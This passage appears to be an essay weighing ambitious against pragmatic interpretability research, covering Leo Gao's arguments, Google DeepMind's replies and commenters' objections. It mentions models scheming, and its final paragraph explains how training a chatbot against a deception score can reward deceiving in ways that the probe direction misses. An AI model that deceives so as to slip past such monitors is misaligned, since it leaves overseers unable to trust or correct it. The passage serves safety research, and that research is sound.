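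Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued for aiming at full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), stressing that this was his personal opinion. He argues first that a model's behavior is often consistent with several hypotheses, so it may not show whether the model is scheming. He compares behavioral tests to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

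Google DeepMind complains that reverse-engineering has progressed slowly and that it is easy to do research that leads nowhere. Gao replies that researchers can measure progress towards understanding, because every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests they have devised. As evidence of progress, he cites circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviors roughly as complex as identifying indirect objects. The circuit for that task in GPT-2 small had 26 heads with 64 channels each. But his team found the small circuits in networks they had trained to be sparse, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone can now explain an ordinary network so simply. Gao acknowledges this difference and expects that researchers can extend the method.

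A commenter on Gao's post questions whether full understanding is possible. The commenter argues that no one can keep track of everything a large network has learned, and that an answer to even one specific question could be wrong because of structure elsewhere in the network. The commenter also asks how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one if researchers settle for more reliable answers. This is a good objection to the word "full", but it doesn't apply to the case for understanding parts of a network in more depth than the current task requires.

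In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic argues that judging research by its expected impact discourages important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how people would use theirs. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements. An example from interpretability partly supports the critic. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with helping researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. But successes chosen in hindsight don't show how often such research leads to something useful. Google DeepMind also doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and it calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several".

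The division of researchers between the two approaches depends on such guesses about payoffs and on how soon people will need the results, but the standard of evidence for a particular claim does not. If a company uses the deception score only to flag answers for human review, success on realistic conversations is the right test. That success is much weaker evidence if developers then train the chatbot to have lower scores, because the training rewards it both for deceiving less and for deceiving in ways that don't show up along *d*. A defender of the ambitious approach raises this problem in the discussion of Gao's post and suggests that methods based on deeper understanding may be harder to evade. That is plausible, because developers who know what sets the score and what uses it can look for ways the chatbot could deceive without affecting it, but it has not yet been demonstrated.
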